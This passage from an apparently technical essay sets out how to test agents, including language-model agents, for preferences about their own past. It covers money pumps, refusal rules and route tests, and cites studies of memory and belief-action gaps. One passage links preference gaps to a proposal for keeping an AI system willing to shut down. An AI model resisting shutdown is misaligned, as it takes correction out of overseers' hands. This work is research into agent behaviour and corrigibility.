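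Rabinowicz also devised a series of offers that exploits agents with foresight. The trader makes three offers in total and repeats any that the agent refuses. The table works through a version in which only the swap from B to A costs money. It starts with the last round because the agent has to predict its later choices before making the earlier ones.

| Round | Agent holds | Outcome if it accepts | Outcome if it refuses | Choice |
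|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A− | B | Accept |
| 3 | C | B | C | Accept |
| 3 | A | C | A | Accept |
| 2 | C | A− | B | Accept |
| 2 | A | B | C | Accept |
| 1 | A | A− | B | Accept |

The agent makes all three trades and ends with A−. Refusing an offer only leaves it one step behind on the cycle, with an item it likes less. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens over any number of rounds, as long as the fees never reverse the agent's preferences.

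Backward induction has a weakness here. To decide whether to refuse the first offer, the agent has to predict what it would do afterwards, even though its own reasoning implies that refusing would be a mistake. An agent that had just made one mistake might expect to make more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a different series. The agent again holds A, but this time accepting an offer ends the trading:

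1. Pay $1 to keep A.
2. Swap A for B for free.
3. Swap A for C for free.

The agent would take C at the third offer. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and would take B. At the first offer, it is choosing between A− now and B later, so it takes A− and pays $1 for something it could have kept for free.

This argument assumes only that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as it has made no mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were not a mistake. The agent would then still be rational at the second offer and would take B. But it prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition.

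The losses can be large. If a one-cent difference in price doesn't change the agent's preferences, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can extend the series to 100,000,002 offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The first offer, which the agent accepts, is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. The second is to swap A for B at $1,000,000.01, and the third is to swap A for C at $1,000,000.

An agent without foresight does better in the three-offer version. It refuses to pay for an item it already has, refuses to swap A for B, then takes C for free. The table compares the outcomes for agents with the same cyclic preferences:

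| Agent | Refusal ends the trading | Trader repeats refused offers | Trader first offers to let it pay to keep A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each trade on its own | A− | A− | C |
| Uses backward induction | C | A− | A− |
| Makes a plan and keeps to it | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |

A tester who uses only one of these series could therefore miss a cycle. Counting laps isn't enough either, since an agent that pays to keep A never gives it up. An agent might also pay just to stop the offers, so the tester should run the same series with three identical items as a control.

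### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen calls the policy in the last row *resolute choice*. A resolute agent looks at all the outcomes it could reach, picks one it finds acceptable, and follows the path to it. In the three-offer series, it might plan to keep A and refuse everything. It then keeps A at the third offer, although a fresh copy that met only that offer would swap A for C. The agent and its copy hold the same item and money and face the same offer, so a route test would detect the difference. The cycle test would not distinguish the resolute agent from a state-based agent whose favourite item is A.

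Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is not a rational way to defend cyclic preferences. He distinguishes six accounts of how a plan could keep an agent from deviating, and objects to each:

| How the plan works | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| The agent follows it while preferring not to | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference, and the plan no longer serves the agent's ends |
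| It changes the agent's preferences | If the agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape, they were irrational |
| It makes deviating impossible | People can break their plans, and tying one's hands is an extra option that the original series doesn't include |
| It creates a second-order preference for steadfastness | Such a preference already belongs among the agent's overall preferences |
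| The agent cares whether it reached the outcome by keeping to the plan | Having made a plan is no reason in itself to keep to it |
| The agent follows it unless it prefers to deviate | The agent still pays to keep A, and if it has no preference either way, deviating isn't irrational |

Rabinowicz agrees that rationality doesn't require resolute choice, but he doubts that exploitable preferences must be irrational. He compares an agent at different times to a married couple who share their belongings. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can charge the wife to swap X for Y, the husband to swap Y for Z, and the wife again to swap Z for X. The couple have then paid three times and are back with X, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks the ability to hold oneself to a plan over time is desirable, much as coordination is for a couple,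 but that someone who lacks it may still choose rationally at each moment.

Gustafsson's objections, if they succeed, show that an ideally rational agent would not use plans to protect cyclic preferences. A tester needs to know whether a particular person or program does so, which the objections don't settle. The distinction between ideal and actual agents also matters for *self-regulation*, a policy of avoiding, where possible, any choice that could lead to an outcome the agent would have rejected at the start. A self-regulating agent refuses to pay for A in the three-offer series. Gustafsson reports Arif Ahmed's reply that such agents escape exploitation even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it matters to a tester, who would see the refusal and might wrongly conclude that the agent has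 no cyclic preferences.

### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley designed the refusal rule for agents that can't compare some of their options. Let A be a telescope with $20, A− the same telescope with $10, and B a guitar. The agent prefers A to A− but doesn't rank B against either. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A− and B would prefer A to B for the extra $10. *Why Not Subagents?* uses a pizza example to show that no utility function fits this pattern. If B had the same utility as both A and A−, then A and A− would have equal utility, but the agent prefers A.

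Such an agent can lose money without acting against its preferences. Suppose it starts with A, and a trader offers first to swap A for B, then B for A−. If it tosses a coin each time, it makes both trades in a quarter of runs and loses $10. An agent that follows the refusal rule may swap A for B, but it won't then accept A−, because it has already given up A, which is better.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal version of the rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may choose any plan it finds acceptable now, unless that plan was worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. If an agent follows this rule and its preferences contain no cycles, it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. The result covers agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that use backward induction, and it extends to decisions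 under uncertainty. The rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open, so it never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

That last advantage disappears if the preferences are cyclic. Suppose the agent from the first series has swapped A for C, and the trader now offers B. The agent prefers B to C, but the refusal rule forbids the trade because B is worse than A, which the agent gave up earlier. The rule keeps the agent from completing the cycle only by making it act against its preference.

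Gustafsson denies that turned-down options should restrict later choices. Once the agent has the guitar, it can no longer get A, so A is a sunk cost. He relies on *decision-tree separability*, which makes the separability that economists tested on people a requirement of rational choice. On this view, the mistake is giving up A when the agent might later settle for A−, so a cautious agent would keep A.

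But Gustafsson has a series that exploits cautious agents too. The agent holds A and can accept one of four offers, after which the trading ends:

1. Pay $10 to keep the telescope and the other $10.
2. Pay $20 to keep the telescope alone.
3. Swap A for the guitar.
4. Swap A for the same guitar with a scratch.

Suppose the agent doesn't rank any version of the telescope against either guitar, and ignores what it has turned down. At the fourth offer, it might keep A or take the scratched guitar. At the third offer, it would take the undamaged guitar, because refusing risks ending up with the scratched one and can't lead to anything it prefers to the undamaged one. At the second offer, it might pay the $20 or wait for the undamaged guitar. At the first offer, refusing risks a loss of $20 and can't lead to anything it prefers to paying $10, so the cautious agent pays $10, although it could have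 kept A for free.

An agent that follows the refusal rule can safely turn down the first offer. It won't pay $20 after refusing to pay $10, and it won't take the scratched guitar after turning down the good one. It ends with either the good guitar or the telescope and all $20. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational agent may let lost options affect its choices. Separability is one answer to that question, whereas memorylessness is a claim about how a particular agent ranks its options.

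### What the agent knows and remembers

The agents in Gustafsson's money-pump arguments remember what they chose and may use it to predict what they will do next. The arguments therefore don't assume an agent without memory, even if it seems that anyone who remembered the earlier trades would refuse to complete the cycle. Gustafsson claims that a rational agent doesn't treat a lost opportunity as a reason in itself.

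An example from Machina tests this claim. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After the toss, she prefers to give the treat to the winner. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. That distinction may be right for judging whether the mother is rational, but if a tester defines the state by who is present and who has the treat, her choice still depends on her history.

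Gustafsson and Rabinowicz insist that the agent must know all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more needn't be a sign of irrationality. That requirement makes sense if the aim is to show that certain preferences are irrational. But a prediction of what an agent will do should reflect what it actually knows about future trades, since many agents will meet offers they didn't expect.

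An agent can also protect itself without knowing which offers are coming. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) describes an agent with cyclic preferences that stops trading in an item once it notices that someone is exploiting it. Its choices then depend on the order of the questions as well as their content. It might pay to go around the cycle once and refuse to go around again, while a copy that hasn't traded yet, with the same item and money, would pay.

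A tester can vary whether copies of the agent know the offers in advance by showing the full list to a random half of them. If those copies stop early while the others complete laps of the cycle, foresight or planning is a likely explanation. If both groups refuse from the start, the tester needs other evidence, such as choices between single pairs of items.

### A route test with A, A− and B

To detect the refusal rule, the tester starts every copy with the guitar and gives it two offers. On route one, the first offer is A, and the copy turns it down. On route two, the first offer is a broken umbrella, which every copy refuses. The second and last offer on both routes is A−. By then every copy holds the same guitar, has the same money and has refused one offer. A copy that follows the refusal rule never accepts A− on route one and sometimes accepts it on route two. A memoryless agent accepts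 A− equally often on both routes.

The copies have to turn down A themselves, or the rule won't apply. If half of them accept A, the tester needs about 200 copies on route one to get 100 that refuse. As with any route that agents choose for themselves, this selection can mislead. Suppose half the copies always prefer the guitar and half always prefer the telescope, whether the telescope comes with $20 or $10. Only the guitar-lovers turn down A, and none of them accepts A− afterwards. On route two, the telescope-lovers are still present, and they accept A−. This difference looks just like the effect of the refusal rule, although every copy is memoryless.

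The tester can guard against this by offering A a second time to some of the copies that turned it down. The refusal rule forbids only options worse than A, so a copy that follows it may accept. A guitar-lover will refuse again. The table shows how many copies in 100 would accept the final offer, if agents that can't rank the options toss a coin:

| Agent | Turned down A, now offered A− | Turned down A, now offered A again | Never offered A, now offered A− |
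|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the refusal rule | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Memoryless, can't rank the guitar | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half always prefer the guitar, half the telescope | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A cycle test would not separate the first row from the third. If the tester starts the copies with A and offers B, the guitar, and then A−, neither group ever ends with A−. Copies that follow the refusal rule either keep A or trade it for the guitar and stop there. Guitar-lovers take the guitar and keep it, and telescope-lovers never give up A. Only the memoryless agent that can't rank the guitar ends with A−, in about 25 of 100 runs.

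After turning down A, an agent that follows the refusal rule behaves as if it preferred the guitar to A−. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines whether many such refusals could eventually make an agent act as if it ranked everything. The answer matters for Thornley's proposal to keep an AI system willing to shut down by using gaps in its preferences. For agents that don't know which choices lie ahead, the paper proves that these gaps don't close at all if no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close.

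The third row could also describe a copy that has no fixed taste at first but settles on the guitar for good when it turns down A. It would then refuse both A− and a second offer of A, just as a guitar-lover would. If the copies are separately trained agents, the tester can reset one that refused both and run it repeatedly on route two. A guitar-lover will refuse A− every time, while a copy that started with no fixed taste will sometimes accept.

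## Separating preferences about the past from memory and belief

If an agent chooses differently after two routes to the same state, it must have carried something from the route to the moment of choice. An agent can keep its past in four places:

| Where the agent keeps its past | Example | How a tester clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent activations, numbers inside a network that change at each step | A game-playing network with built-in memory | Reset them to their starting values |
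| The context window, the text a language model reads before it answers | A chat assistant | Start a new conversation |
| Written notes | An assistant that keeps a diary file | Restore the file saved before the route |
| Updated weights | A robot that goes on learning while it works | Reload the saved weights |

A policy with no record of its past always passes the same-state route test, because it responds only to what it observes now. If its observations are the same, so are its probabilities of choosing each action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent of this kind. At every step, a language model received a full map of a small grid and was told whether it held a key, but got no record of its earlier positions or moves. If a tester brought this agent to one cell by two routes, any difference in its choices would be due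 to chance. The test would not show whether the model cares about its past, because the model has no way of knowing what its past was.

A tester should therefore report which of the four stores the agent has. The tester should also decide in advance how to treat written notes, since the diary file may appear in snapshots of the environment. If only the agent reads the file, it counts as memory, and the tester can leave it out of the comparison. If another program acts on its contents, the file is part of the state.

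An agent may also use its memory only to see its present situation better. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (Da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) describes networks that build a graph one edge at a time and try to produce each finished graph with a given probability. In one half-built graph, a standard network cannot tell two possible new edges apart, so it adds each half the time, even if the target probabilities are 90 and 10 percent. With a memory of when each point in the graph last changed, the network can tell the edges apart and match those probabilities. Its next step can now depend on the order in which it built the graph, although its target concerns only the finished graph.

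### Why wiping the memory doesn't settle the question

The agent that wants to have been to both B and C chooses differently after A–B–A than after A–C–A. To find out whether this difference comes from a preference about the past or is a side effect of memory, the tester wipes the agent's memory when it arrives back at A and repeats the test. The difference disappears because the agent no longer knows where it has been. But it would also disappear for an agent that merely repeats moves it finds in its transcript. A preference about the past can affect a choice only through memory, so wiping the memory removes the preference's effect along with the confound.

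Wiping is still a useful check on the rest of the setup. If the agent still chooses differently after the tester has cleared every store they know of, then either the two environments were not in the same state or the tester missed a store.

The tester can separate the two explanations by giving copies of the agent the same facts about the route in different forms. In the triangle, one group of copies could read a full transcript of the moves, while another reads only a list such as "B: visited. C: not visited."

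| What the copy receives | Wants to have been to both B and C | Repeats moves it finds in its transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | C after A–B–A, B after A–C–A | B after A–B–A, C after A–C–A |
| List of places visited | C after A–B–A, B after A–C–A | No difference |
| Nothing | No difference | No difference |

Both versions of the list name both positions, so neither route shows the agent one name more often than the other. The tester can also reword the list, for example by naming only the places the agent has not yet visited, and check that the result stays the same.

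### One history in three forms

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, compared ways of presenting the history when one language model takes over another's work. In their shopping task, an agent buys six compatible products, one per session, from a shared budget. The second model received the earlier sessions as the raw record, the same record without the first model's reasoning, or a summary of each session.

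One habit that Choi and colleagues measured was the length of a product search. Working from its own history, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per search on average, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. The effect of an inherited history is

shift = (v′ − v)/(w − v),

where v is the recipient's average with its own history, w is the other model's average with its own history, and v′ is the recipient's average with the other model's history. A shift of 0 means the recipient behaved as usual, and a shift of 1 means it matched the other model. The word counts below are approximate and follow from the shifts.

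| Form of the inherited history | Small model with the large model's history | Large model with the small model's history |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 (7.9 words) | 0.85 (4.5 words) |
| Without reasoning | 0.44 (5.7 words) | 0.70 (5.1 words) |
| Summarised | −0.17 (3.1 words) | 0.46 (6.2 words) |

The small model wrote long searches when it could read the large model's full record, and went back to short ones when it read a summary. It was probably imitating the text, since a preference that depended on what had happened in the earlier sessions should have remained when the model read a summary of them. The result for the large model is less clear, because nearly half the shift remained with summaries. The summaries may have kept some of the small model's style. The small model also made more wrong purchases, so the large model often took over in a different state.

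The difference in state weakens the whole comparison. To reduce it, Choi and colleagues looked separately at pairs of histories with the same successes and failures in every earlier session. Models still tended to do better after taking over from a stronger model and worse after a weaker one, though the effects were smaller. A session counted as a success only if the agent bought exactly the right product, so these paired histories contain the same purchases if they have no failures, but may contain different purchases in sessions that failed.

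One of their examples comes close to a proper route test. The small model continues from either its own history or the large model's, and both histories record the same correct purchases. With its own history, it then searches in a few words and buys the wrong item, whereas with the large model's history it searches in more detail and buys the right one.

The summaries also differed from the raw histories in more than form. A raw history reads as the model's own earlier turns, while the summary described what "the previous assistant" had done. An agent that cares about its own past might act on the first and ignore the second. Summaries can also lose useful facts. Across shopping, travel planning and web search, the small model completed 28.6 percent of the remaining sessions with the large model's raw history but only 14.7 percent with summaries. Choi and colleagues can't say how much of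 that drop came from missing facts rather than missing examples of good work.

A summary can itself affect behavior, regardless of which model did the earlier work. In the web-search task, the two models made about three and four searches per session with their own raw histories, but about eight and ten with summaries of each other's work. Neither could have picked up this habit from the other, since both searched less when they had their own histories. A tester should therefore edit the histories from both routes in the same way, and compare summaries with summaries and raw records with raw records.

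### Transplanted memories

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) moved whole memories from one agent to another. Their simulated world has 50 language-model agents that post and send messages on three social platforms without any assigned goal. Each agent has a persona, which is a fixed description of its character, and a memory that it writes itself. In one world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

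They then gave this agent's memory to 20 of the ordinary agents, left their personas alone, and tested them on 40 tasks outside the running world. They scored behaviour by its distance from the ordinary agents' average, with 1 as the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. Ordinary agents scored 0.187 on average, the authoritarian agent 0.898, and ordinary agents with its memory 0.604. The memory therefore moved them

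(0.604 − 0.187)/(0.898 − 0.187) = 0.59,

or about 60 percent of the way to the authoritarian agent.

Alisch and colleagues also restarted the world from a saved point after swapping two agents' memories and conversation records. This is closer to a route test than the experiment in which models inherited a drifting investment fund, because the platforms and the other agents start out the same and only the record of the past differs. One ordinary agent took 49 actions over the next 24 hours with its own record, but none with the record of the authoritarian agent, which had already fallen silent. In another swap, an agent that would have sent 53 directed messages sent 1,148 with a more active agent's record.

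An agent's record of the past can greatly change its behaviour while its persona and surroundings stay the same. But a memory transplant changes the facts in the record as well as their form. An agent whose notes record that nobody answers its messages has a reason to stop writing, even if it cares only about the future. All 20 recipients in the task experiment also got their memories from the same authoritarian agent, and a different donor might have had more or less influence.

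A follow-up could separate the effect of the facts in a history from the effect of how it is written. To vary only the writing, the tester would have two agents with different personas write up the same series of events. To vary only the facts, the tester would have a third model turn two different series of events into plain lists in the same style. The tester could also vary only whose past it was, by telling some copies that the events happened to them and others that the events happened to a different agent.

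### Carrying on a pattern

*Pattern continuation* means continuing a sequence of actions because the context makes the next step predictable, whether or not that step serves the agent's goal. It needs its own controls because changing the form of the record may not remove it. A bare list of completed steps can also make the next step predictable, as a full transcript does.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped language models in the middle of household, science and shopping tasks. They replaced every statement of the task with "xxxx", left the earlier actions and current surroundings in place, and told the models they could ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81 percent of its responses in household tasks, 37 percent in science tasks and 95 percent in shopping tasks.

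In the household tasks, the agent acted 99.7 percent of the time when the context pointed to a definite next step, and 28.9 percent of the time when the context left the choice open. For example, an agent that has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe has an obvious next step, opening the safe, even though it can't know that anyone wants the phone in there.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with a complete new one for which the originally recorded next action was wrong. They counted how often models took that action anyway, before and after 800 steps of training on recorded demonstrations. The table gives the percentages for three of the seven models:

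| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Training a model to restate the task before each action did not solve the problem. In one case, a model holding a phone wrote, correctly, that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone in a drawer.

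These experiments change the goal while keeping the history fixed, the reverse of a route test. They also don't separate the influence of past actions from that of the present surroundings. A model that puts a phone in the nearest drawer may be responding to the drawer, which is part of the present state. The experiments do show that a model can choose an action its goal gives it no reason to choose, so a tester who finds a difference between routes can't assume a preference caused it.

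The tester can check for pattern continuation in three ways:

- **Give both routes the same ending.** The agent waits at A for two rounds after each round trip, so both routes end at (A, $8, 2) and the last two actions match. An agent that follows its most recent steps should now choose the same way after both. One that wants to have been to both places still goes to the one it has missed.
- **Use routes on which the two explanations disagree.** After A–B–A–B–A, an agent that continues the pattern goes to B again, while one that wants to have been to both places goes to C.
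- **Delete the goal.** If the prompt tells a model to visit both places, the tester can repeat the test with that instruction removed. If the difference between the routes stays just as large, the instruction isn't what produces it. This check works only for goals that the tester assigns.

Liu and colleagues also found a model using its past actions as evidence. With the task missing, Qwen3.5-Plus saw that it had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It reasoned that the user probably wanted grey ("otherwise why click it?") and decided to buy. The earlier click affected its next action by changing what it believed about the goal.

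### A door that may be open

An agent often learns something about the world along its route, and this knowledge may change its choices even if it doesn't care about the past. Suppose a state-based agent reaches a closed door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. The room behind it is worth $3 to the agent. Trying the door costs $1, which the agent loses if the door is locked.

There are two routes to the door, with the same cost and length. On the first, the agent gets a signal that says "unlocked" or "locked" and is right 80 percent of the time. On the second, it gets no signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the door is unlocked after an "unlocked" signal is

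(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and after a "locked" signal it is 0.2. If the agent thinks the door is unlocked with probability q, it expects to gain 3q − 1 dollars by trying it.

| What the agent saw | Probability that the door is unlocked | Expected gain from trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.5 | $0.50 | Tries the door |
| "Unlocked" | 0.8 | $1.40 | Tries the door |
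| "Locked" | 0.2 | −$0.40 | Leaves |

The agent always tries the door after the second route, but only half the time after the first. A tester might mistake this for strong evidence of history-dependent preferences. Keeping the door in the same condition in every run doesn't remove the difference. If the door is always unlocked, the agent tries it 80 percent of the time after the first route and 100 percent after the second. If it is always locked, the figures are 20 percent and 100 percent.

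The proper comparison holds the belief state fixed as well as the state of the environment. One way to do this is to give the agent two independent signals that disagree. The probability that the door is unlocked is then

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5,

the same as with no signal at all. A state-based agent that updates correctly tries the door after either route, whichever signal comes first.

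Real agents may not update correctly. Suppose an agent treats the first signal as 60 percent reliable and the second as 90 percent reliable, because the second is fresher in its memory. After "unlocked" and then "locked", it puts the chance that the door is unlocked at 14 percent and leaves. After "locked" and then "unlocked", it puts the chance at 86 percent and tries the door. The agent makes opposite choices even though both routes contain the same evidence and it cares only about where it ends up.

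Errors of this sort are a practical concern with language models. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities models gave after seeing new evidence with those they would have given if they had correctly updated their earlier probabilities. The average gap was as large as 30 percent. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent has updated its beliefs correctly.

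### Four controls for belief

Just before the choice, the tester tells every copy in both groups all the facts, including whether the door is unlocked. If the difference between the routes came from what the agent had learned about the door, that difference should disappear.

However, full information can make one option so much better that a preference about the past doesn't affect the choice. Suppose an agent also dislikes entering a new room after taking the first route, and would give up 50 cents to avoid it. If the door is unlocked, going in is worth $2 after the fee, so the agent goes in after either route and the tester can't detect the dislike. If the tester raises the fee to $2.80, the gain is only 20 cents, so the agent goes in after the second route but not after the first.

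The tester also has to know which facts matter. Telling a model everything about the curtains on sale wouldn't remove its belief that the user wants grey ones.

For each run on the first route, the tester starts a partner run on the second route and shows it the same signal. In 100 pairs, about 50 will see "unlocked" and 50 "locked". If the agents are state-based, both members of a pair will try the door after seeing "unlocked" and leave after seeing "locked", so the tester counts the pairs whose members choose differently. This works even if nobody knows whether the door is locked, and it preserves the uncertainty of the original choice.

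The two members must have equal reason to trust the signal. An agent may trust what it saw through a window more than a report of what another agent saw. The tester can avoid this difference by giving both members the same written message, with the same statement of how reliable it is.

Partner runs give the model matching evidence, but it may draw different conclusions from that evidence in each run. To check, the tester copies each transcript just before the choice. One copy of the model makes the choice, and another, in a separate conversation, gives the probability that the door is unlocked. Asking people about their beliefs can change what they do next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with language models by using separate conversations for beliefs and actions.

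Experimenters need to check that reported beliefs predict choices. If copies that report an 80 percent chance try the door no more often than copies that report 20 percent, their choices seem to rest on something else. Equal reports after both routes would then be no evidence that belief played the same part in both.

### How far to trust reported beliefs

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind their decisions. They used four medical diagnosis tasks with 200 cases each. A model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the patient as having the condition or not, or declined to decide.

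Their first test checks whether a model's report contains everything the model knows that bears on its decision. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of heart disease for each of 90 patients. It diagnoses 30 of them as ill, and 15 of those are. It diagnoses the other 60 as healthy, but 12 of those are ill. In total, 27 of the 90 patients are ill, so the reported 30 percent is accurate overall. But the illness rate is 50 percent among the patients diagnosed as ill and 20 percent among the rest. The model's decisions separated the patients better than its reports did, so it was using information the reports left out.

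All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how much information the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone, then from the report and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5 percent on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, 6 percent for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' reports were therefore fairly good but incomplete summaries.

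The second test checks whether choices move in the right direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 more the results were consistent with choices not moving in the wrong direction. The only clear failure was Llama 4 Scout on the task about children with fever.

A tester can adapt the first test to the door by looking only at copies that came by the first route and report a 50 percent chance that the door is unlocked. If 70 percent of them try the door when it is unlocked and only 30 percent when it is locked, they are acting on a signal that their reports don't reflect. A preference about having taken the first route would not produce this pattern, because all of these copies took that route. Equal rates wouldn't rule out a difference in belief, though, since a route could make every copy too confident in the same way.

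Yamin and colleagues also assume that the value of an action may depend on the hidden fact but not on what the agent has observed. They point out that without this restriction, preferences alone could explain any pattern of choices, with no role for beliefs. But a route tester can't adopt the restriction unchanged, because the route is part of what the agent has observed. The restriction would rule out preferences about the past, and the tester would have to attribute every difference between routes to belief.

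A second kind of choice can help distinguish a preference about the past from a change in belief. Suppose one agent tries the door more often after the first route because it has become more confident that the door is unlocked, and another does so because it likes entering rooms more after that route. The tester can offer each agent a bet that pays $1 if the door is unlocked, whether or not it goes in. The agent whose confidence changed will pay more for the bet after the first route, while the other will pay the same after both routes.

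Before using bets to measure an agent's beliefs, the tester should check how the agent bets when it knows the odds, for instance on drawing a red ball from a box with eight red balls and two blue ones. Pal and colleagues found that language models in a betting market often did not even bet in the direction of their own beliefs, including strong models whose answers were accurate or well calibrated.

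The grid-world experiments by Okcu and colleagues give further reason for caution. In these experiments, gpt-oss-20b had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They forced it to choose a move at many points in its reasoning and, in separate queries, asked it six questions about its current situation. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with at least one of the six answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

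A model's choice can therefore change while its answers about the world stay just as accurate. Its confidence in those answers may still have changed, since accuracy measures only whether each answer was right.

The wording of the reasoning strongly affected the choice. Okcu and colleagues took the start of the model's reasoning from one decision and placed it after the map from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally chosen with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen with that map. The transplanted text may have caused the model to misjudge its position.

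A second experiment avoids that problem. Okcu and colleagues added a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. Even when the model had given its first choice a probability of at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its first choice in only 9.6 percent of cases across all levels of confidence.

In a route test, the reasoning an agent wrote along the way may affect its choice, even if its beliefs and preferences are the same after both routes. The tester should run the test with and without that reasoning in the transcript. Removing the reasoning may also remove facts that the agent recorded nowhere else, so both versions should include a plain list of those facts.

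### Preference or habit

Suppose agents that reached the same state by two different routes still choose differently when they read only a plain list of what happened. Suppose also that both groups know the same facts, report the same beliefs and pay the same prices for bets, and that their beliefs predict their choices. Then something about the route is affecting their choices, and neither the form of the record nor any belief the tester measured explains it. Either a preference about the past or a habit would have this effect.

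For example, a designer might train an agent in a version of the triangle that pays a $5 bonus for having been to both B and C, then end the bonus and tell the agent it has ended. If the agent still goes to C after a trip to B, it may have come to value having been to both places, or it may have learned to go to C after B without valuing the result. The route test gives the same answer in both cases.

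The tester can separate a preference about the past from a simple habit by changing the price and the means of travel. An agent that values having been to both places at $5 should pay $4 for the second visit and refuse to pay $6. If the usual move to C stops working and a new ferry goes there, it should take the ferry. An agent with a simple habit is more likely to ignore the price or keep trying the old move. These tests are less decisive for an agent trained on many different prices and means of travel. Its habit may adjust to new ones much as a preference would, and the more fully it adjusts, the fewer choices can distinguish the two.

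## Cycles taken to explore or to gain thinking time

If a state-based agent knows where a lap of the triangle leads and would gain nothing on the way that it couldn't gain by waiting at A, it never plans a costly lap, because waiting is better. But an agent that cares only about where it ends up may still take costly laps if it learns something on the way round, uses the extra rounds to work out its next moves, or loses track of where it is.

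### A network that walks in circles

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network lost 0.1 for every step, gained 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off, and gained 10 for finishing the level.

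If we ignore the discount on later rewards, these rewards come from a potential function equal to the number of boxes on targets, plus 10 if the level is solved, minus 0.1 for each step taken. Unlike circling the lagoon in CoastRunners, a loop here can't earn any reward, and a four-step loop reduces the total reward by 0.4.

The agent often walked in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty, after merging any that overlapped. Most began in the first five steps of a level.

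The network is recurrent, so it carries its internal activations from one step to the next, and each step gives it more computation before it has to push a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was circling to gain time to plan. To detect the plan, they trained a *probe*, a simple model that predicts from the activations which way the agent will eventually push a box off each square. They compared its predictions with what the agent later did using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed pushes and false alarms and has a maximum of 100 percent. When they altered the activations to change the probe's prediction, the agent's next action changed to match in about half of cases, so the probe was detecting information the agent used.

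They then compared steps inside cycles with steps taken at the same point in other runs, on hard levels:

| | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan's F1 score at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tended to circle when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster while it circled. The faster improvement is weak evidence by itself, because a plan that scores 51 percent has more room to improve than one that scores 68 percent.

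Three interventions give stronger evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take six *thinking steps* at the start of each level. During these steps it saw the board and its network kept running, but it did not move. About 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared, compared with about 60 percent in a smaller network of the same type.

They also waited until the agent was about to start a cycle and instead gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then took the same path as it had after walking the cycle, for at least 30 steps. Half of the solutions to the training levels are 30 steps or shorter, so the walk itself usually made little difference.

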